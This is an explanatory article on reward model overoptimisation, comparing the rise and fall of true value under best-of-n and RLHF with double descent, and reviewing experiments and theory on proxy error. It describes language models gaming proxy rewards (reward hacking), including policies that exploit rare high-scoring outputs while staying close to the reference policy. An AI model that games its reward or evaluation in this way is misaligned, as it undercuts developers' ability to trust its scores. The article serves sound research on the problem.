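# Double descent in proxy optimisation: when true value falls and when it rises again

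## What the curve shows and what double descent means

Proxy optimisation is the practice of pushing a system towards high scores on a measurable stand-in (the proxy) because what is really wanted (the true value) is too costly or too vague to measure. Often true value rises with the proxy score at first, then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In double descent, a better-known curve from machine learning, a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model, its training time or its training data grows. The similarity between the two curves raises the question of whether further optimisation can ever reverse the fall in true value.

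### A reward model choosing among answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested a simple form of proxy optimisation on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with known answers. A language model wrote N answers to each problem, a second model, OASST, scored each answer, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. Accuracy rose with N, peaked, and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising.

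The proxy here is the score from OASST, and the true value is correctness. OASST is a reward model, a model trained to score answers, usually from human judgements. The language model that wrote the answers is the reference policy ("policy" means anything that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over responses). Best-of-n means drawing n answers from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Overoptimisation is the stretch of the curve where a larger n raises the score and lowers accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used the term for this kind of decline.

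Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Best-of-n uses the same reward model but leaves the weights alone and picks the highest-scoring of n answers. With either method, optimising the score too far can lower the true value of the answers.

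Neither the fall nor the later rise has to occur. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had one language model write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a harder set, and scored the same answers with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the eight curves showed a statistically supported fall. The researchers then gave them the answers alone. For one reward model, Tulu, correctness on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and was about six percentage points lower at N = 256. When they kept the usual input format but masked the question, the fall shrank to under one point, which they could not distinguish from zero. The unfamiliar format therefore probably contributed more to the fall than the missing question did. GSM8K showed no supported fall in either format, although Huang and colleagues had found one there with OASST.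 Whether a fall occurs seems to depend more on the particular pairing of reward model and answers than on the task.

In a wider set of public data, Gui and colleagues found that falls were rare and occurred only in code generation. However, that data had only 32 answers per prompt, so it could not show a fall that starts at 200 answers.

### Measuring how hard one has optimised

For best-of-n, the number n is itself a measure of optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning has no n, so researchers usually measure how far the optimised distribution of answers, q, has moved from the reference policy, p. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence:

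KL(q‖p) = the average, over answers y drawn from q, of log( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a special case in which one samples from the reference policy until an answer falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability under that policy, so it is larger for rarer sets.

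Best-of-n has a simple formula, and the derivation is short. Replace each answer by its percentile u in the proxy ranking, from 0 to 1. Single draws from the reference policy spread evenly over that range, with density 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average works out at −1/n, and therefore

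KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 1 this gives zero, at n = 4 about 0.6 nats and at n = 64 about 3.2. At n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, the same distance as sampling only from a set of answers that the reference policy produces roughly once in 370 draws. Because the growth is logarithmic, reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000, so OpenAI used best-of-n for small amounts of optimisation and reinforcement learning for more. In settings such as summarisation, its researchers typically reached around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true value began to fall.

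The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have used it as an exact equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most make the good output certain, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, yet the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above fails here because it assumes that no two draws tie. The formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, which is often true for long free-form text but never for yes-or-no answers.

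Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in true value, so KL is a poor guide for comparing optimisation pressure across methods. It can still rank amounts of pressure within one method.

### Double descent in supervised learning

Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples and tests it on examples it has not seen. In the classical account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as the model's capacity grows. A model with too little capacity, such as one with too few adjustable parameters, misses the pattern in the data. Adding capacity lowers the error until the model starts to fit noise in its training examples, and then the error rises. Textbooks advised choosing the capacity at the bottom of the U.

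Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to the right. They took 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and fitted models with more and more random features, equivalent to a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. The error first followed the U, falling and then rising sharply to a peak at 10,000 features, one for each example, where the model could not classify digits at all. This peak is at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly. Past the threshold, the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named the whole shape double descent.

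Every model to the right of the threshold fits the training data perfectly, so fit can't explain why the larger ones do better. At the threshold there is essentially one way to hit every training point, and it produces a contorted curve. With more parameters there are many ways, and the fitting procedure in these experiments takes the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the overall size of the coefficients from about 695 to about 159 and made the curve visibly smoother. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the same explanation in more general terms. Once all the candidates fit perfectly, their training loss is the same, so the choice among them depends on a preference for simple solutions.

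The blog post that accompanied *Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 paper discussed below, contains an example that shows one source of that preference. It illustrates the second descent by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of a cubic. A polynomial with barely enough terms to pass through every sample swings wildly, while one of degree 1,000 also passes through them all but follows the cubic closely. A reader pointed out that the chosen polynomials had a built-in bias towards low-degree terms, and that without it the high-degree fit overfitted badly too. The researchers agreed that the choice matters, but noted that even then the very large fit went wrong only in local spikes and had a much lower error than the one near the threshold.

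Double descent is neither new nor specific to neural networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the shape to a 1989 experiment in which Vallet and colleagues used a linear classifier, with the number of training examples on the horizontal axis. According to the paper, the shape depends on the number of examples relative to the model's complexity.

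*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) made that idea precise enough to cover modern networks. It defines the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches close to zero training error. Test error peaks where this number roughly equals the number of examples used in training, and there are three ways to cross that point.

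Model size is one of the variables that can produce double descent. Image classifiers trained on data with 15% of the labels deliberately corrupted got better, then worse, then better again as their width increased.

Another is training time, since longer training lets the same network fit more examples. The test error of a large network fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. For medium-sized networks, which can only just fit their data, test error followed a simple U-shaped curve, and they did best when training stopped early.

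The third is the number of training examples. A fixed model has spare capacity when there are few examples and less as more are added, so it crosses the threshold in the opposite direction. For some mid-sized translation models, 18,000 training sentences gave worse results than 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) reproduces the effect in one of the simplest models in statistics.

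It is less clear how often double descent happens outside experiments designed to show it. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the effect most strongly with corrupted labels, though some of their peaks remained on clean data. In an experiment in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the training-time version disappeared when the label noise was removed. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that ordinary regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages extreme fits, removes the effect, and they note that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. The second descent also may not last. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the test loss of large image-generating networks falls a second time as training continues, but that the networks then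 drift back towards memorising their training data.

### From error to value

An error curve turned upside down is a curve of value. Double descent then means that value rises, falls and rises again. The second rise distinguishes it from overoptimisation, in which value rises and falls only once. Huang and colleagues' accuracy curve on GSM8K and the Tulu curve on MATH-500 both show overoptimisation.

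People often confuse overoptimisation with double descent because the two curves look the same up to the bottom of the dip. Anyone who sees a falling curve has a reason to continue if they think it is double descent, but to stop if they think it is overoptimisation. Telling them apart during the fall requires either measurements further along the axis or an argument about what causes the decline.

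It also matters what the horizontal axis measures. A developer can train the reward model once, freeze it, and then raise n or run reinforcement learning for longer, in which case all the points on the curve share one proxy and differ only in optimisation pressure. Alternatively, the developer can hold the pressure constant, for instance at n = 1,000, and refit the reward model on more and more human comparisons, which gives a different proxy at each point. Gao and colleagues varied both, and found that more comparisons generally led to higher true value after optimisation.

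Double descent applies very differently to the two axes. Fitting a reward model is supervised learning, so its error could in principle peak at some number of comparisons and then fall, and true value might dip and recover as a result. A frozen reward model has no such threshold to cross as n grows. In supervised learning, the closest analogue to optimisation pressure is training time. More passes over a fixed training set optimise the training loss harder, and performance on new data does sometimes recover after getting worse. But training loss and loss on new data are the same measure taken on different examples, which is not usually true of a reward model's score and true value.

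### Overfitting, overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimised model does improve on the proxy measure, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy was not quite the right measure to begin with. His examples include long, confident answers that score well without being helpful.

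Goodhart's law covers the second case. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers start using it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Some researchers treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, with the training loss as the proxy. Nobody may train on the test set, so one trains on a different sample, and usually on a smooth loss function instead of the accuracy one cares about. On this view, training improves both the proxy and the goal until it has exhausted what they have in common. After that, the proxy keeps improving and the goal frequently gets worse. True value can therefore fall in both overfitting and overoptimisation, whereas the popular version of the law leaves open whether it falls or only levels off once a measure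 stops being informative.

The analogy holds for the fall in true value, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a recovery. In supervised learning, a very large model can fit its training labels exactly and still do well on test data because the same rule, give or take some noise, produced both sets of labels. If human raters reward confident prose over correct answers, even an exact and smooth fit to their ratings is a fit to the wrong target, and another million comparisons from the same raters will not correct it.

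In practice, a reward model is usually trained on too few comparisons, and on comparisons that miss part of what people want. Experiments do not always include both faults. Gao and colleagues took their labels from a gold reward model, a larger fixed model whose scores counted as the truth. The labels were therefore correct by definition, and any errors in their proxies came from limited data, limited model size and imperfect training.

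## How to measure true value against optimisation pressure

Plotting true value against optimisation pressure requires measuring true value at many points. Neighbouring points on the curve may differ only slightly, so each one takes many judgements, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a gold reward model in place of human judgements, and researchers were still following their design in 2026.

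### An experiment with a known truth

The design has five steps. The figures below are the ones that Gao and colleagues chose.

1. Fix a gold reward model. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions.
2. Have the reference policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and label each pair with the gold model. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons in this way and kept back a tenth of them for testing.
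3. Train a proxy on the labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimise against the proxy, with best-of-n or with reinforcement learning. The language model usually had 1.2 billion parameters, and the learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common choice for language models.
5. Score the resulting answers with both reward models at each level of pressure, average over many prompts, and plot the two averages. The researchers shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

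With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising.

The gold model is still only a stand-in for people, as one of the paper's examples shows. The prompt was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, at −0.34, and best-of-30,000 one about potholes, at 0.55. The gold model thus rated a wrong answer above the right one. A claim of a second rise needs averages over many prompts, and in this paper those rose and fell only once. The riddle's gold score went up, down and up again, but it comes from one set of draws for one prompt.

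A judge can also share the proxy's mistakes. In *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, OpenAI's researchers judged best-of-n answers with a second reward model trained on a separate part of the human comparisons. The second model's scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected those scores to be too generous at much larger n, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too. Gao and colleagues similarly worry that, because reward models resemble one another, their own results with a gold model may not carry over to people.

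### One batch of answers, a whole curve

Gao and colleagues measured the gold score of best-of-n with an estimator from *WebGPT*. It takes one batch of N answers to a prompt, finds the answer with the highest proxy score in every possible subset of n answers, and averages the gold scores of those winners. Running best-of-1,000 directly would discard 999 answers for each gold score it measures, and would need new answers for every other n.

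Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the batch from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The answer in place i wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and gᵢ is the gold score of the answer in place i, then

estimate = the sum, for i from n to N, of gᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Four answers are enough to estimate the curve from n = 1 to n = 4. Suppose that their gold scores, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The estimate for n = 1 is the average, 0.425. For n = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the estimate rises to 0.483. It then falls to 0.375 for n = 3 and to 0.2 for n = 4, which is the gold score of the answer with the highest proxy score.

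*Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this estimator standard practice and notes that it needs N true labels per question. The same labelled answers can be reused to test more proxies. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. This required more than a million gold scores, which a model can supply but human judges cannot.

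The estimate is least reliable at the right-hand end of the curve, where a second rise would appear. When n equals N, it depends on a single answer per prompt. The points are also calculated from shared answers, so a few unusual ones near the top of the proxy ranking can distort that whole end. An upturn that begins only as n approaches N is weak evidence of a second rise until someone repeats the measurement with a larger batch.

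True labels are sometimes much scarcer than this. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, worked out how to estimate the curve from one true label per prompt. Their method predicts the winners' value with a model, then corrects the prediction with the labelled answers, weighting each by how many times more likely best-of-n is to choose it than the reference policy is. If there are no ties, an answer at percentile u of the proxy ranking has weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, the winner's density from the previous section. At n = 256, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20 and a median answer has practically none, so a handful of labels determines the estimate. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was almost nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8. The prediction model alone gave very narrow intervals that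 practically never contained the true value.

Schweisthal and colleagues also plotted full curves for GSM8K, using 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems. With OASST as the proxy, accuracy peaked and then fell, as Huang and colleagues had found.

### The two fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues plot gold scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to the policy, KL behaves like a squared distance, so d is closer to an ordinary distance. They write R for the average gold score and fit two constants, α and β. In both formulas, α controls the early gain and β controls the loss that eventually overtakes it.

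For best-of-n, they found

R = d(α − βd)

The slope of the gold score is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or an n of about 1,400. The curve is very flat around the peak, with scores of 1.18 at n = 100 and 1.16 at n = 60,000. Best-of-n becomes worse than no optimisation only beyond 25 nats, or an n of about 200 billion.

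For reinforcement learning, the formula is

R = d(α − β log d)

Here the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5 (about 20 nats), where the gold score is 1.79. The gold score returns to zero at about 148 nats.

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted gold scores well in new runs up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each run and comparing it with the rest, but they had chosen its form after seeing the experimental curves.

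The second formula also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the problem but extrapolated much worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d, but the best fits had very small powers, which give nearly the same curve as the logarithm. The formula therefore summarises the measured runs well but has no theory behind it. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

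### One peak by construction

Neither formula can produce a second rise. For positive β, the slope of each curve falls steadily as d grows, so it crosses zero once and the curve has a single peak. A second rise requires a peak followed by a trough, and no choice of α and β gives both. Fitting either formula therefore rules out a second rise regardless of the data.

A good fit is therefore weak evidence about what happens further along. Take a made-up curve with one extra term:

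R = d(1 − 0.25d + 0.015d²)

Up to 10 nats, this made-up curve stays within 0.09 of the best-of-n example above. It then diverges, falling to a low point slightly below the reference policy's level at about 72 nats before turning upward, and at about 130 nats it rises above its first peak. There is no reason to think that real gold scores follow this curve, but measurements up to n = 60,000 would hardly be enough to distinguish it from the best-of-n example. This makes no practical difference for best-of-n, because reaching 72 nats would take more draws than anyone could make, but reinforcement learning has no such limit.

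Even the position of the first peak is uncertain if the data end before it. In the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 nats.

Other shapes are possible in principle. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to true value plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so a larger n can't lower true value. The paper also cites theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true value can fall first and then improve, a shape that Gao's formulas could match only with negative constants. Gao and colleagues showed that the eventual fall happens regularly in one family of experiments, but an inaccurate proxy with the right ranking never causes one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore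 goes too far in describing the fall as a "structural guarantee" for any flawed proxy.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

The number n, its logarithm, KL and d all increase together, so switching the axis from one to another stretches or squeezes the curve but doesn't add or remove turning points, including the start of a second rise. On a linear axis of n up to 60,000, the decline in the best-of-n example takes up nearly 98% of the width, although it covers less than 4 of the 10 nats of KL.

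The axis matters a great deal when comparing methods, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n. Best-of-n always searches close to the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. A change in style that affects neither reward model's score still adds to the KL, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot and add little KL.

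Gao and colleagues found reinforcement learning and best-of-n much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger gain in proxy score at first to reach the same gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n did. A developer can also watch the proxy score during training, but each proxy has its own scale, so curves for different proxies need rescaling before comparison.

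KL divergence also depends on direction. The usual version averages over answers from the optimised policy, and the reverse version averages over answers from the reference policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of n − 1 − log n on the reverse version for best-of-n. At n = 1,000 that limit is 992 nats, while the formula for the usual version gives 5.9. A report of "the KL" therefore needs to specify the direction. The usual best-of-n formula overstates the distance when the same answers come up repeatedly. Beirami and colleagues offer a closer estimate for this case, based on the reference policy's probability of producing the winning answer.

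### Reward model size, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better when Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, holding the language model at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly logarithmically with its number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, they could keep α the same for every proxy and let only β fall as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have large effects in that formula. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20.

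The size of the language model mattered less. When the researchers compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, so the more capable model did not seem to find the proxy's weak points sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Results were similar with a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion one. If this held generally, a developer could find the safe amount of pressure on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but two sizes from one family of models are weak evidence that it does.

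In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model and the reference policy, to keep the two close. Gao and colleagues varied this penalty in a separate experiment and left it out of their other runs. At any given KL, a penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Runs with a penalty followed the same gold curve as runs without one but stopped at a lower KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping. This suggests that a penalty can keep a model from going past the peak gold score but can't raise that peak.

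The researchers warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO also restrains each step from moving far from the recent policy. This restraint slows the growth of KL and seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

### Methods that train on preferences directly

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) or related methods. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline. The proxy is then implicit in the trained model. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy.

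Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same curve in this setting. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, applying DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, to 92,000 comparisons. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that ties the model to the reference policy. A weaker constraint let the model move further from that policy, so each training run gave a point at a different KL. Instead of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare the new summaries with those in the dataset, and measured how often the new ones won.

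The win rate rose and then fell with KL for all three methods. With weak constraints, most runs of the largest models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for summary length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

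Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data could not distinguish the two shapes. All three curves have only one turning point. GPT-4 judged summaries of only 256 posts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about three percentage points, so small features would have been hard to see.

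The proxy also changes during these experiments, because it is implicit in the language model's own weights and every training step updates them. In that respect, the fall in true value resembles a network getting worse as it trains for longer, which sometimes reverses in supervised learning. Rafailov and colleagues stopped every run after one pass through the data, so their results don't show what longer training would do.

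### Later measurements

The rise and fall have also appeared outside OpenAI's models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced them under PPO with the openly available OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version in 2026, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), chiefly to study the effect of more comparison data. Gao and colleagues covered a wider range with best-of-n, so the newer experiment provides no new evidence about what happens beyond 10 nats.

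Testing a proxy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute for measuring the curve, although it takes much less compute because it skips the optimisation. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the accuracy of the implicit proxy had little or no relation to the win rate under DPO and SLiC. Wang and colleagues report a similar finding for generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of only producing a number. Versions that reasoned before judging did consistently better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy was trained against them.

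## Why true value falls under a fixed proxy

### When it does not fall

Suppose a reward model's scores are calibrated, so that answers with a score of 3 have an average true value of 3, and likewise for every other score. Best-of-n chooses by score alone, so the average true value of the answers it picks equals their average score, and a larger n raises both. The same holds for any method that makes answers more or less likely purely according to their scores. Individual scores can therefore be badly wrong without causing a fall. True value falls only if high scores overstate it so much that answers near the top of the ranking are worse on average than answers further down.

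A proxy can be unbiased without being calibrated. With an unbiased proxy, answers with a true value of 3 have an average score of 3, but the answers with the highest scores can still be worth much less than their scores. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, gives an example with ten actions. Five are each worth $10, and estimates of their worth have a typical error of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates have a typical error of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, yet the highest one is for a losing action about 90% of the time.

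Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. Their remedy is to start with a prior belief about what actions are usually worth and adjust each estimate towards it, adjusting noisier estimates more strongly. The adjusted estimates are calibrated if the prior and the assumed noise levels are right. Arbital points out that a wide search tends to find cases where these assumptions are wrong.

True value can fall even when the only output the proxy overrates is rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three outputs with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest score. Suppose the reference policy produces them 49%, 50% and 1% of the time. The correlation between proxy score and true value is then 0.94. Best-of-n raises average true value from 0.75 to 0.87 at n = 5, but lowers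 it to 0.58 at n = 100, and at n = 1,000 it selects the worst output almost every time.

### Independent errors

Much of the theory starts from a simple model:

proxy = true value + error

Assume first that the error is independent of true value, so that good and bad answers are equally prone to it. If both quantities are normally distributed, average true value rises in a straight line with the proxy score, and the slope is

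Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of true value, the slope is 1/4. The winner of best-of-10 then has a score of about 3.1 and a true value of 0.8, both measured in standard deviations of true value above the average. At n = 1,000 the figures are 6.5 and 1.6, and at n = 60,000 they are 8.5 and 2.1. Three quarters of each gain in score is error, but true value keeps rising with n.

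Other errors behave differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved this for several distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They keep only the top fraction of options by proxy score, then shrink that fraction towards zero.

With exponential errors, and true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, true value rises and then levels off. Each extra unit of error is rarer than the last by a constant factor. Once the selection threshold is high enough, raising it further therefore removes good and bad options in equal proportion, and the mix stops changing. If the average error is 0.1, true value levels off at about 0.9. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect, because further optimisation neither helps nor harms.

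With normal errors, they found that the correlation between score and true value among the surviving options shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. Average true value keeps rising as this happens, so a weakening correlation does not by itself mean that true value is falling.

True value does fall when errors follow a power law, which makes extreme errors much more common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x^2.5. To pass a threshold of 4, an option worth 1 needs an error above 3 and an option worth 0 needs an error above 4, so the better option is about twice as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, it is only 2.5% more likely to pass. As the threshold rises, the survivors come to resemble the original options, and their average true value, which rose at first, falls all the way back to where it began. Over part of this range, score and true value are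 negatively correlated among the survivors. At a threshold of 4, survivors worth 0 have an average score of 6.7, while survivors worth 1 have an average score of 6. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation a strong Goodhart effect.

The outcome depends on whether true value or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. If true value has a sufficiently heavier tail, the highest scores mostly belong to options that really are exceptional, and optimising the proxy keeps raising true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case benign.

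El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be. Under their rule, the safe limit is about the top half of options when the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.9, and the top 14% (an n of about 7) when it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume power-law errors and a bounded true value, and they don't carry over to the paper's other examples. In one where true value also has a power-law tail, the rule would set the limit at the top 1 in 256, but true value began to fall only at around the top 1 in 4 million.

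### Why a KL penalty does not cure heavy tails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference policy, where the reward model should be more reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can still fail when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

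Suppose a proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. If we change the policy so that answers scoring above t come up with probability 1/t, and leave the rest of its behaviour alone, the average score rises by about 1.5 whatever t is, because the rarer answers have proportionally higher scores. The KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.08 nats at t = 100 and less than 0.002 at t = 10,000. At t = 10,000, the new policy behaves like the reference policy 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise produces an answer scoring above 10,000. If those high scores are due to error, average true value barely changes. This kind of change can raise the average score as high as one likes while keeping the KL as close to zero as one likes.

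Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, although true value only returns to the reference average. They acknowledge that these policies are one of many families that score highly, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think the problem is likely when a developer caps the KL or steers it towards a target. Once scores are already high, making the rare exploits more extreme raises the average score without increasing the KL, and letting the quality of ordinary answers slip carries little penalty.

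This trick would incur a large penalty if distance were measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is based on squared probability ratios. The same change would have a divergence of about 100 at t = 100 and 10,000 at t = 10,000. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a guaranteed minimum gain in true reward from the proxy reward and a penalty of this kind. However, in one of the paper's counterexamples, no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards.

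Optimising the proxy still raises true value when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(λ × score), where λ grows as the penalty weakens. The score is true value plus error, so this factor is the product of e^(λ × true value) and e^(λ × error). If the two are independent, the error factor averages out, and true value is distributed as if the developer had optimised it directly with the same λ. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value has no upper bound.

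They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that a Llama chat model had written. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference policy, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. The theorem requires enormous scores that a policy can reach while staying close to the reference policy. The search found nothing like them, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

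If the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true value, true value does not fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall repeatedly, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it was independence. They allow, though, that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

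### Errors that depend on true value

A proxy's error is unlikely to be independent of true value, as it would be if it were random noise added equally to good and bad outcomes. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary cases, but it may fail in the unusual cases that strong optimisation leads to. In Arbital's example, an AI system trained to produce smiles as a sign of happiness ends up making tiny molecular smiley faces.

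Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably violate the assumption, and they show that the obvious ways of relaxing it don't work. True value can fall even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. In their counterexample, true value has a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. Average true value is 0.74 among answers that score above 1, but only 0.32 among those that score above 4. Making the proxy more accurate for the best answers has caused this fall, because an answer with no error needs a true value above 4 to score above 4, and such answers are far rarer than mediocre ones with a large enough error to score that high.

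At extreme thresholds, mediocre answers with true value close to 1 dominate because they need the least luck to pass. Average true value therefore slowly climbs back towards 1. The paper mistakenly gives the eventual limit as zero.

True value can even fall without limit, provided it has no lower bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options, so the highest scores come from ever worse options.

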